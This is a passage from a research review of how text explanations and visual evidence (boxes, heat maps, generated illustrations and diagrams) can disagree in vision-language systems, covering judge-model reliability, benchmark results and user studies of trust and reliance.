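Gao and colleagues report the boxes and explanations separately, so it is unclear how often a good explanation came with a bad box. Their examples include this combination and the reverse. The text and box meant to explain a mismatch can therefore disagree with each other. For example, the text may be right that a hat is the wrong colour while the box surrounds someone's shoes.

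Errors are hardest to mark on the image when the sentence mentions something absent. If a caption describes limes in a bowl of tomatoes, an annotator can box the tomatoes, but if it describes a kettle on an empty stove, there is no object to box. Annotators had to mark the region that "grounds the error", with no separate rule for absent objects. One person might mark the burner where the kettle should be, and another the whole stove. If the stove is four times as large as the burner area, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.25 and fail at every threshold, although both are reasonable. When the absent object has no likely location, such as a dog somewhere in a park, only the whole image is complete evidence of the error.

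A reader also needs to know whether a box marks evidence for or against the caption. The bird system's box for a missing backpack made the false caption look better supported, whereas in GAVEL, a box around an empty stove is evidence against the caption.

### Judges that make little use of the image

Judge models can also go wrong by relying on the text they are supposed to check. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had models choose the better of two answers about an image, then repeated the test without the image. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. No model's score fell by more than about four percentage points on either of two benchmarks when the image was removed.

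In one example, a judge model compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a picture. One answer correctly stated that the picture does not show the name. The other gave a name and claimed that it was carved into a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although when asked the question directly, the same model correctly answered that the name was not visible.

Zou and colleagues attribute this to a preference for informative answers. In their main comparison, judges' accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when people preferred the less informative answer than when they preferred the more informative one. The gap was smaller, but still present, when the answers were equally long. They propose having the judge first correct both answers against the image, then compare the originals with the corrected version. This improved accuracy by up to 9.8%.

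Choosing between two answers invites this bias toward detail, because helpfulness and detail are legitimate criteria. A judge that rates one sentence at a time has less reason to reward detail, but it can still invent evidence. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef asked Llama 3.2 Vision, a small model from 2024, whether an image supported a statement. When the images were completely black, the model said they supported the statement in 84% or 90% of cases, depending on the order of the options. For the statement "2 basketball players", it described two people in basketball jerseys.

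Pitta and colleagues also scored how similar the model's explanations were in meaning to human ones. The score was about 0.87 with both the real photographs and the black images. Similarity to a human explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

Newer judges can do well on simpler tasks. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether 1,045 descriptions of visual puzzles correctly identified the main elements and agreed with people on 92.8% of them. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97.4%.

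The second figure is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two judges agreed with each other more often than GPT-5.2 agreed with people. GPT-5.2 differed from the human label on about 75 descriptions, but from the other judge on only about 27. Both judges must therefore have given the same label, different from the human one, on at least 48 descriptions. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but a second judge from another company would not have caught these cases.

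### How well current models see

The judge models in most of these experiments are a year or more old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly at least once.

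The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four similar versions, and a stricter score counts a group only if the model answers all four versions correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this score. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on whole groups.

If each try had failed independently about 3% of the time, only about 60% of the groups would have passed. The actual figure is much higher because failures tended to recur on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was 97.8% with one try and 97.9% when at least one of four tries had to be correct, so asking again almost never corrected an error. A judge like this is very reliable on most pictures, but repeating the check would do little for the few it misreads.

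Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Saito and colleagues found similar weak points in judges.

When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. A judge that reasons longer may therefore follow an argument better without getting much better at seeing whether the argument's first premise is true.

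The high scores also depend on the choice of questions. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 2,876 image questions that three people had all answered correctly, and removed those that current models found easy. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.8% on single tries in Kelly and colleagues' test, solved 65.6% of these questions within three tries. It was the best of eight models but solved only 27.5% of the counting questions. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them, and people solved 96.1%.

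One picture in *HumanSightBench* contains a speech bubble with the misspelled word "cirto". Four models from different companies each read it three times, and all twelve answers were "Grito", the Spanish word for "shout". If an explanation made the same mistake, any of these models, used as a judge, would probably approve it, but a person who looked at the first letter would not.

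## Generated illustrations: pictures that do not show what the text describes

Visitors to the Statue of Liberty can climb an inside staircase to a viewing area in the crown. In *UEval*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked several AI models why people can stand on the statue and told them to include a realistic picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash drew a nonexistent outdoor platform above the statue.

Readers can't use a generated picture to determine whether the text is right, as they could with a photograph. Here they can check both the text and the picture against the real statue, but an illustrated story about a dragon has no real subject to check against.

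Pictures also have to be more specific than sentences. The instruction "Draw a circle for the head" doesn't specify the circle's size, but an illustration has to show one. Such added details are not mismatches, and a good test has to distinguish them from contradictions.

Pictures in a series can contradict each other as well. In a guide to drawing a cartoon cat, GPT-5-Thinking labelled two pictures "step 5". In another guide, Gemini 2.5 Flash turned a shirt around between the first and second pictures, then turned it back in the third.

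### Where information gets lost

One way to make an illustrated answer is to join a language model to a separate image generator. The language model writes the answer and a short description of the picture, and the generator receives only the description. Suppose the answer explains that waves turn a headland into a cave, then an arch, then a free-standing stack. If the description mentions only "coastal cliffs shaped by waves", the generator doesn't receive the stages or their order.

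Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A High Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation*, tested a way to recover some of what the description leaves out. A vision-language model compares the picture with the question and the full answer, and a language model then rewrites the description for another attempt at the picture. Human raters' average score for how well the text and picture worked together rose from 4.04 without this step to 4.35 after one round and 4.52 after three. Ratings of the text stayed at 4.42 throughout, so the improvement came from the pictures.

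A separate generator also starts from scratch with each picture. *Bridging the Consistency Gap* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a cat from an earlier picture to jump. The next picture may show the cat jumping but with different fur, because the request didn't mention the fur. The paper's remedy is a written record of the objects in the scene, their attributes and their relations. A program updates only the entries that a request affects and passes the whole record to the generator.

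The other way is to have one model produce both text and pictures. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, ILLUME-X. It places words and encoded pictures in a single sequence, so it can use all the earlier text and pictures when it generates a new picture.

A model can have the full text and still generate a picture that does not follow it. The model forms each picture gradually from random noise, and a setting controls how strongly the text guides this process. Raising that setting from 2 to 8 increased the score on one group of tasks from 5.35 to 5.69. Having the model first write a description of each picture raised the score to 5.91, even though the model already had the full text.

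Some models can produce both text and pictures, but not in one response. Li and colleagues had to ask Janus-Pro, BAGEL and at least two other models each question twice, once for the text and once for the picture. Because the two were generated separately, nothing ensured that the picture matched the text.

Neither design is clearly better. On ISG-Bench, an earlier test of such answers, ILLUME-X and a system built from separate components both had an average score of 6.26. In either design, an inaccurate picture may result from the model failing to infer what to draw. When Li and colleagues added GPT-5-Thinking's written reasoning to the question about the statue, GPT-5-Instant and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced more accurate pictures of the crown's interior, but BAGEL did not.

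### A score for how text and pictures work together

Feng and colleagues also built a test with 4,000 questions, 500 from people and 3,500 generated by their system. It scores how complete the text and picture are, how good the picture looks, and how well the text and picture work together (image-text synergy). The scale evidently runs from 0 to 5. The table shows average human ratings for six of the 13 systems they compared.

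| System | Text complete | Picture complete | Picture quality | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 | 4.05 | 4.08 | 4.41 | 3.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 with FLUX | 3.94 | 4.06 | 4.43 | 3.81 |
| BAGEL | 2.97 | 3.92 | 4.18 | 2.81 |
| Anole | 3.06 | 2.95 | 2.89 | 2.25 |
| VARGPT-v1.1 | 3.13 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 0.72 |
| D-DiT | 0.38 | 3.51 | 3.29 | 0.37 |

The synergy score is high when text and picture complement each other and low when they are unrelated or one repeats the other. Synergy therefore differs from agreement. The instruction "Slice the onion thinly" and a picture of a thinly sliced onion match perfectly, but the pair could lose points for redundancy.

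The averages suggest that synergy mostly reflects whether the text or the picture is missing or poor. Ten of the 13 systems had a synergy score within 0.25 points of the lower of their two completeness scores. D-DiT's synergy score almost equaled its very low text score, and VARGPT-v1.1's was close to its low picture score. Anole was the clearest exception, with a synergy score 0.70 points below its picture score. Its text and pictures could have mismatched often, or its text could have failed on some questions and its pictures on others.

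To score answers automatically, Feng and colleagues trained a judge model on 38,400 human-rated examples. On 9,600 others, 95.4% of its scores were within one point of the human rating, but that is a wide margin. Human synergy ratings for GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 had a variance of 0.64, so a judge that gave all of that system's answers a 4 would have a typical error of about 0.8. The trained judge's typical error for synergy, across all systems, was 0.67. It can separate good systems from bad ones, but it is probably much less reliable at identifying individual answers with a wrong picture.

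### How an average can hide a mismatch

Wang and colleagues use a more detailed rubric. For each picture, a judge model scores three kinds of consistency with the text: concepts (whether the right objects appear), relations (whether they are arranged and interact as described) and details such as colour and number. It also scores the picture's quality, meaning its clarity, plausibility and appearance. With consistency $C$ and quality $Q$ both on a scale from 1 to 10, the picture's score is

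$$S=0.6\,C+0.4\,Q$$

A polished picture that contradicts the text might get 4 for consistency and 9 for quality, which gives (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 9) = 6.0. A plainer picture that fits the text better might get 6 for both, which also gives 6.0.

The consistency score can hide a mismatch in the same way. An illustration of the water cycle might have all the right objects and details, but arrows that show rain rising from the sea to the clouds. It might get 10 for concepts, 1 for relations and 10 for details. If the three count equally, its consistency score is 7, and with a quality score of 9 it gets 7.8 overall.

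The full rubric then averages the score for single pictures with three others.

| Model | Text and pictures together | Single pictures | Series of pictures | Text alone | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ILLUME-X | 4.07 | 6.44 | 5.62 | 5.25 | 5.34 |
| Emu3.5 | 4.09 | 6.66 | 4.87 | 5.69 | 5.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.32 | 6.39 | 4.34 | 5.29 | 4.84 |

All three models did best on single pictures and worst on text and pictures together. The gap was largest when Gemini 3 Pro answered questions about images, with scores of 9.76 for single pictures and 2.00 for text and pictures together. Its average on these questions was 5.44, the best of the three models.

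A low score for text and pictures together does not always mean that they contradict each other, because the score also covers relevance, logical order and originality. Wang and colleagues give no figure for how closely the judge's scores match people's, and their own model's lead of 0.01 is too small to matter.

*UEval* has 1,000 questions, each with its own list of about ten requirements. About half the requirements concern the text and half the pictures. An answer's score is the percentage of requirements it meets.

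| Model | Average | Text | Pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 66.4 | 83.8 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 75.5 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5-Instant | 65.2 | 77.7 | 52.8 |
| Emu3.5 | 49.1 | 64.6 | 33.6 |
| Reference answers | 92.2 | 96.8 | 87.8 |

GPT-5-Thinking came first on average, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second, produced pictures that met more of the requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash would therefore have been the better choice for someone who wanted a reliable illustration.

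One requirement for a guide to drawing an emoji is that each picture must match the action in the step with the same number. This tests directly for a mismatch, but it is one of ten requirements, so an answer that fails only this one still scores 90%. The judge model's verdicts matched people's on about 90% of individual requirements, although other judge models gave some of the same answers very different total scores.

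### Whether the next picture fits

A vague text is easier to illustrate correctly than a precise one, so models that write their own text have an advantage if they write vaguely. *IntReal* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by giving every model the same text, taken from 600 illustrated travel guides, encyclopedia articles, recipes and stories. The model receives the text and pictures up to a certain point and has to generate the next picture.

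Beforehand, a vision-language model had listed what the next picture should show, based only on what came before it. A judge model checks the generated picture against this list. If the picture meets $K$ of $R$ requirements, its context fidelity is

$$CF=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } K=0\\[2pt] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{K-1}{R-1} & \text{if } K\ge 1\end{cases}$$

With five requirements, a picture that meets only one scores 0.5, and a picture that meets three scores 0.75. If the text describes a woman in a red coat feeding two ducks beside a frozen pond, a picture of a woman alone in a kitchen could still score 0.5 because it includes a woman.

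The requirements are also predictions, and the original pictures did not always meet them. Yu and colleagues kept a text if its pictures together met at least half of the requirements and each picture met at least one. A generated picture can therefore miss a requirement without contradicting the text.

The table shows context fidelity beside two other scores. Text richness is the share of a model's own texts that were at least as informative as the originals. The last column is the average of all seven scores in the test.

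| Model | Context fidelity | Text richness | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana 2 | 76.70 | 90.80 | 84.84 |
| SenseNova-U1-8B | 87.29 | 21.83 | 71.88 |
| SenseNova-U1-8B, trained on similar texts | 83.02 | 28.17 | 72.31 |
| SenseNova-U1-8B, with reinforcement learning added | 85.57 | 27.83 | 73.81 |
| BAGEL, trained on similar texts | 74.19 | 17.50 | 63.83 |
| Emu3.5 | 65.60 | 14.02 | 58.95 |

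Google's Nano Banana 2 had by far the best average, but its pictures were less faithful to the context than those of SenseNova-U1-8B, an open model. Text richness accounts for about ten points of its 13-point lead over SenseNova. Training SenseNova on similar texts raised its average slightly, but its context fidelity fell by more than four points.

If every picture met at least one of five requirements, a context fidelity of 76.7 would correspond to about 3.1 requirements met per picture. The best model's score of 87.3 would correspond to about 4.0, meaning it missed about one requirement in five.

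To check the automatic scores, experts compared pairs of answers from different models. They agreed with the automatic result in 83.3% of 750 comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%. This figure averages five of the measures, including context fidelity. It isn't directly comparable to the 95.4% for synergy, because a score can be within one point of the human rating and still put two answers in the wrong order.

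### Turning the text into questions about the picture

A judge who scores a picture out of ten must decide how much a reversed arrow matters. A more precise method turns the text into yes-or-no questions and checks the picture against each one. For a picture of a cat asleep on a red mat, Lin and colleagues suggest asking whether the cat is asleep, whether the mat is red and whether the cat is lying on it. A language model writes three such questions for each answer, and a trained judge model answers them. The verdicts matched those of human raters 87.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% when the same fixed criteria were used for every picture.

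The method works well for labelled diagrams. In *CAGE*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested school diagrams with prompts such as one that lists nine parts of the human digestive system to label. Suppose a system writes: "Food passes from the stomach into the small intestine. The pancreas releases enzymes into the small intestine." Its diagram spells every label correctly, but the line from "stomach" ends at the liver, the food arrow points the wrong way and the pancreas has no arrow.

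| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Is there a label "stomach"? | Yes |
| Does its line end at the stomach? | No |
| Is there a label "small intestine"? | Yes |
| Does its line end at the small intestine? | Yes |
| Is there a label "pancreas"? | Yes |
| Does its line end at the pancreas? | Yes |
| Is there an arrow between the stomach and the small intestine? | Yes |
| Does it point to the small intestine? | No |
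| Is there an arrow between the pancreas and the small intestine? | No |
| Does it point to the small intestine? | Skipped |

The diagram passes six of the nine questions scored, or 67%. The program skips the tenth question because it depends on the ninth. Counting it as a "no" would penalise the missing arrow twice and lower the score to 60%. A check that only looked for the three labels would give this diagram 100%. The list of failed questions is more useful than the percentage because it shows what to redraw.

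However, questions based on the text can miss things that the diagram adds. If the diagram also had an arrow from the liver to the stomach, none of the ten questions would cover it. *SciFlow-Bench* (2026) describes a method that can detect such additions. A program converts the finished diagram into a graph of its parts and connections, then compares it with a graph of the original figure from a scientific paper. An extra arrow appears as an extra connection, although the program can also misread a correct diagram.

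### Errors in scientific diagrams

Image generators often get the labels in diagrams wrong. Kukreja and colleagues tested generators on 400 prompts from school biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, and used a text-recognition program to check for the required labels. GPT-4o's image generator rendered 73.8% of the labels exactly, DALL-E 3 rendered 64.3%, and the best open image generator rendered 18.7%. The errors included misspellings such as "Mitochondra", missing labels, invented labels and labels placed away from the part they named.

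If errors were independent, GPT-4o would get all nine digestive system labels right in about 6% of its diagrams ($0.738^9\approx0.065$). The true figure is probably higher if errors cluster, as they seemed to in the bird sentences.

When GPT-4o wrote computer code to draw the diagram instead, 97.2% of the labels were exact, because ordinary software then renders the text. A correctly spelled label can still be in the wrong place, since the language model determines where it goes. These diagrams also averaged only 2.1 out of 5 for visual appeal, compared with 4.2 for GPT-4o's generated images. *CAGE* combines the methods by drawing the diagram with code, restyling it with an image generator and then printing the labels again. With this approach, 92.4% of the labels were exact and the appeal rating rose to 3.9.

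Newer image generators still make many errors on harder diagrams. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tested nine systems in April 2026 on 1,300 illustrations from natural-science journals. Experts wrote a prompt for each illustration, and a judge model checked every label, object and relation that the prompt required. A misspelled label gets no credit. A label with the right wording gets half a point for being legible and half for being attached to the right part. The scores below are averages out of 1.

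| System | Required labels | Required relations | Required objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.389 | 0.573 | 0.809 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.361 | 0.529 | 0.793 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.333 | 0.541 | 0.772 |
| FLUX.2 | 0.289 | 0.424 | 0.724 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 0.087 | 0.265 | 0.632 |

Because some labels get half credit, the share that was fully correct can't be higher than the score. So in GPT Image 2's average illustration, at least 61% of the required labels, 43% of the relations and 19% of the objects had something wrong with them. Some of the label errors may be harmless differences in wording, since a prompt can describe a label without giving its exact text.

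The test also counted additions, meaning text or relations that matched neither the prompt nor the original figure. In GPT Image 2's illustrations, these made up about 52% of the text and 14% of the relations. An added label isn't necessarily false, and a misspelled label may count as both missing and added.

Clearer instructions did little for the best systems. When a language model reorganised the prompts into a structured list of what to draw, GPT Image 2's score for following them rose only from 0.663 to 0.666, while HunyuanImage-3.0's rose from 0.358 to 0.461. GPT Image 2 evidently lost most of the information while drawing, not because of how the prompt presented it. Three experts rated 1,080 of the pictures, and their scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 or 0.89 with the main judge's, depending on the measure.

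A diagram can have correct labels and still show the opposite of what the text describes. In diagrams of cell signalling, an arrowhead means that one molecule activates another, and a blunt end means inhibition. Chen (2026), in *Can AI Draw Science?*, lists inhibition drawn as activation as a typical error. For example, the text might read "PTEN inhibits PIP3" while the line between the two molecules ends in an arrowhead.

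Chen had two judge models decide whether each picture showed each required component and relation. In a pilot with 16 pictures per system, two general-purpose image generators met 80% and 64% of these requirements. These figures are rough because the pilot covered only eight diagrams and the judges gave the same score to only 43% of the pictures.

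## What mismatches do to people's trust and decisions

Several papers state that mismatches reduce users' trust in a system. Hendricks and colleagues write that a system will probably lose trust if it names typical features without checking that they are in the photograph. Pramanick and Rossi write that incoherent explanations may give people false beliefs about a robot and make its explanations harder to trust. Neither paper measured trust.

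Hendricks and colleagues asked crowd workers whether their bird explanations were more informative with or without boxes. The workers judged the version with boxes more informative in 41.9% of cases and the two versions equally informative in 49.3%. The researchers present this as support for the idea that people trust grounded explanations more, but the workers never compared correct boxes with incorrect ones. A box can also seem informative and still mislead, like the one around a backpack that wasn't there.

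### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is what people feel about a system, and researchers usually measure it by asking them. Reliance is whether people follow the system's advice, and it is appropriate when they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

The difference matters because losing trust in a wrong answer is a good outcome. Suppose people have to choose between two options, and a system gives the right advice in a share $p$ of cases. If they follow a share $a$ of the right advice and reject a share $r$ of the wrong advice, their own accuracy is

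$$p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

If 75% of the advice is right ($p=0.75$), someone who follows all of it scores 75%. Someone who follows 90% of the right advice ($a$) and rejects 60% of the wrong advice ($r$) scores 82.5%. If mismatches then make this person more suspicious of all advice, so that $a$ falls to 80% and $r$ rises to 70%, the score drops to 77.5%. A mismatch works as a warning only if it makes people reject wrong answers without making them reject too many right ones.

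### When a mismatch can serve as a warning

A mismatch can help users spot a wrong answer only if wrong answers come with mismatches more often than right answers do. In Wu and colleagues' test of answers with boxes, a wrong box was a good reason to doubt Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it had to name an object, but hardly any reason on questions about attributes or on yes-or-no questions. On those two kinds of questions, a user who rejected every answer with a wrong box would have rejected many right answers.

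People also have to notice the mismatch. Suppose someone asks what colour umbrella the man in a street scene is holding. The system answers "green" and draws a box. A woman nearby has a green umbrella.

| Colour of the man's umbrella | Box around the man's umbrella | Box around the woman's umbrella |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Answer and box are both right | Right answer, wrong umbrella |
| Red | Answer visibly contradicts the box | Answer and box agree, but both are wrong |

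A hurried reader may only check whether the umbrella in the box is green. In the lower left, the box is correctly on the man's umbrella, so this check exposes the wrong answer. In the lower right, the box is wrongly on the woman's umbrella, and the reader misses the error. Moving the box from the man's umbrella to the woman's would therefore make the explanation more coherent but also more misleading.

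People say they would treat a visible error as a warning. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), which studied explanations for bird identification, one participant said they would not believe the system if it mentioned red feathers that weren't in the photo. Two others thought boxes around the relevant parts of the bird would help them spot the system's mistakes. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, where people could compare written explanations with the evidence, one participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic. Another found some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused". These comments show how people think they use explanations, which may differ from how they actually use them.

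### Guessing whether the system was right

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park and colleagues tested whether explanations help people recognise a wrong answer. Judges saw a photograph, the question if there was one, the correct answer and an explanation. They then guessed whether the system's answer was right without seeing it. The system was right in half the cases.

| What the judges saw | Questions about photographs | Activities in photographs |
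| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Text from a model without the heat map step | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and heat map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The explanations clearly helped, but the benefit of adding the heat map is less certain. The paper doesn't give the number of judgements, but all the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit 200 per condition. With that many, the 8.5-point gain on questions would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the four-point gain on activities could easily be chance.

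Unlike users, the judges also knew the correct answer. If the correct activity is mowing a lawn and the explanation describes vacuuming, the system has obviously made a mistake. A user would have to find the mistake by comparing the explanation with the photograph.

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 participants to predict whether a system would correctly answer a question about a photograph. Participants completed 10,513 trials in total and didn't see the correct answer until they had made their prediction. One group of 15 saw no explanations. Four other groups of 15 saw particular kinds, such as heat maps or a combination of text, boxes and a graph of the objects, and the last group saw every kind.

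Explanations improved people's predictions significantly only when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 when it was right). This supports the idea that explanations can warn people. However, people's ratings of how helpful an explanation was were a poor guide to how much it helped. People predicted better with explanations they had rated as more helpful when the system was right, but worse when it was wrong.

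The group that saw every kind of explanation did no better than the others. In interviews afterwards, some said conflicts between the explanations had confused them, and others said they had been given too much information. Alipour and colleagues didn't analyse the conflicting cases separately, so it is unclear how much the conflicts mattered.

The text and boxes came from descriptions that people had written for the photographs, and the system's attention only determined which ones to show, so most of the text was probably true. When two explanations conflicted, the conflict may have been over which objects had influenced the answer, which is harder for a user to check than whether a boy is standing.

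### Bird names beside pictures of other birds

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that a mismatch can warn people. In the study, 136 people each identified 12 birds, first alone and then with a system's suggestion and an explanation. A test at the start classified 83 of them as experts and 53 as non-experts. The suggestion was right for six birds and wrong for six, and each set of six had three correct explanations and three incorrect ones.

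About half the participants saw three photographs of similar birds as the explanation. An explanation counted as incorrect if at least two photographs showed a different species from the one the system named. The photographs had no labels, so only people who recognised the birds could see that the name and the pictures didn't match.

The experts could evidently tell when the photographs didn't match the name the system suggested. When they had identified a bird correctly and the system then suggested a wrong name, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match that name, but only 29% of the time if the photographs did.

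The mismatch probably doesn't fully explain this, because in about 60% of the cases where the name was wrong and the photographs didn't match it, the photographs showed the correct species. An expert who had answered "Tennessee warbler" might see the system suggest an orange-crowned warbler beside three pictures of Tennessee warblers. Those pictures cast doubt on the suggestion and also confirm the expert's answer. Photographs of an unrelated bird might have been a weaker warning.

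Non-matching photographs also made people more likely to reject good advice. Non-experts who had been wrong at first were 26 percentage points less likely to switch to the system's correct answer. For experts the drop was 16 points, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Overall, non-experts' final answers were right for 49.3% of the birds when the photographs matched the suggestion and 36.7% when they didn't.

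Non-experts had little to gain from a warning in this task, because most of them couldn't have replaced a wrong suggestion with the right name. The published figures imply that they identified only 6% to 8% of the birds correctly on their own.

The other participants saw written explanations from a version of Hendricks and colleagues' bird system. Incorrect text lowered non-experts' accuracy from 48.8% to 42.9%, a difference of ten birds out of 168. It did not significantly affect whether experts kept a right answer when given wrong advice.

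These results for text are hard to apply to mismatches, because Morrison and colleagues compared each sentence with a bird guide's description of the suggested species, not with the photograph. If the suggestion was right, a sentence that contradicted the guide would usually contradict the photograph too. If it was wrong, a "correct" sentence could describe features that the bird in the photograph didn't have, and an "incorrect" one could describe the bird accurately.

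People may also differ in how easily they notice problems in text or pictures. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) analysed what appears to be the same study and found that people's cognitive styles, such as a preference for words or images, affected their decisions.

### Text and heat maps in medicine

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared text explanations, heat maps and the two combined in a study with 85 doctors and medical students. All were trained to read chest X-rays, but none were specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 cases, 20 with each kind of explanation and 20 with none. For every case, a system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

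Participants liked the text best. They estimated that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text and a heat map.

Text was most misleading when it contained accurate observations but supported a wrong suggestion. Checking those observations doesn't reveal that the suggestion is wrong. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation's content was correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. When a wrong suggestion came with an explanation rated as more correct, people given only a text explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with the system than people given no explanation.

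Adding the heat map to the text also lowered participants' accuracy by 5.7 points when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. Across all cases, the four conditions didn't differ significantly.

The heat map may have reduced errors partly because it sometimes contradicted the text. For example, the text might describe fluid at the base of the left lung while the heat map highlighted the right shoulder. But heat maps were also less persuasive by themselves, so adding one may have made the whole explanation less convincing. Time doesn't explain the difference, because people spent almost as long on a case with text alone (42.8 seconds) as with both (43.1 seconds).

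Kayser and colleagues can't separate these possibilities because the radiologists rated whether the content was correct, not whether the text and heat map agreed. Someone could label the existing cases for agreement as an easy first test, although cases with and without a mismatch would probably differ in other ways, such as how difficult the X-ray was to read.

### Agreement persuades people even when it means nothing

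Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) varied agreement more directly in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each price once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the verdict based on both, and half the participants also saw the other two. Half of each group also received written explanations.

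The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not make the combined verdict more likely to be right.

| Situation | Response | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They agree, advice right | Followed the advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| They agree, advice wrong | Rejected the advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
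| They disagree, advice right | Followed the advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| They disagree, advice wrong | Rejected the advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Visible agreement made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. They caught a third fewer errors, but their accuracy on these cars rose from 62.5% to 66.3% by the formula for accuracy above. Accuracy rose because most of the advice was right, and anyone who followed all of it would have scored 75%. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would have missed the loss in error detection.

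Visible disagreement had practically no effect, which counts against the idea that any inconsistency makes people suspicious. Participants saw no on-screen explanation of what a disagreement meant and never found out whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't learn to use the disagreements. Mishra and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier research. In one study, inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance only on wrong answers, while in another, a disagreeing second opinion reduced reliance on both right and wrong answers.

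A conflict between two price assessments is also less obvious than one between a sentence and a marked region of an image. A car can look well kept and still have high mileage, so both assessments may be reasonable. But if a sentence says that a boy is sitting and the marked region shows a boy standing, the mismatch is easy to see. People might well react to it even though they ignored the disagreement about the cars.

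The result for agreement probably applies more widely. Both verdicts on a car came from the same model, so they could share the same error, as could a sentence and a box from one vision-language model. If people treat the box as independent confirmation of the sentence, a model that misidentifies an object and then draws a neat box around it will be more convincing than it should be.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

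None of these studies kept an answer and its written explanation fixed while changing only whether the marked region agreed with them. Morrison and colleagues came close with their bird photographs, but they used different birds in different cases. Mishra and colleagues controlled the system's accuracy but studied separate verdicts on a price.

An experiment could build on the umbrella example. Each participant would answer a question about a photograph, see the system's answer with a sentence and a box, and then answer again. Everyone would see the same answer and sentence, but the box would be around the man's umbrella, the woman's umbrella or a bench, and some people would see no box. Every photograph would appear in all four versions, each shown to different people, so that difficult photographs couldn't distort the comparison.

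Half the answers should be wrong, and the questions should be hard enough that people sometimes need help. Researchers could then measure appropriate reliance by how often people followed right answers and rejected wrong ones, and ask separately how much people trusted the system. They should also ask whether people noticed anything wrong with the box. Otherwise, if the mismatch had no effect, researchers couldn't tell whether people overlooked it or saw it and didn't care. Mishra and colleagues had this problem because they didn't record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts.

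To detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong answers that people reject, the experiment would need about 385 judgements of wrong answers for each version of the box, and more if each person judged several photographs. When the advice was wrong and the verdicts agreed, Mishra and colleagues had about 240 decisions on each side of their comparison, involving only eight different cars.

Researchers could tell a second group after each question whether the system was right, and make mismatches more common beside wrong answers. If these participants became better at rejecting wrong answers, that would show that people can learn to use mismatches as warnings. The same design would work in medicine with archived X-rays, where researchers could create a mismatch by keeping a sentence about the left lung and moving the marked region to the right lung.
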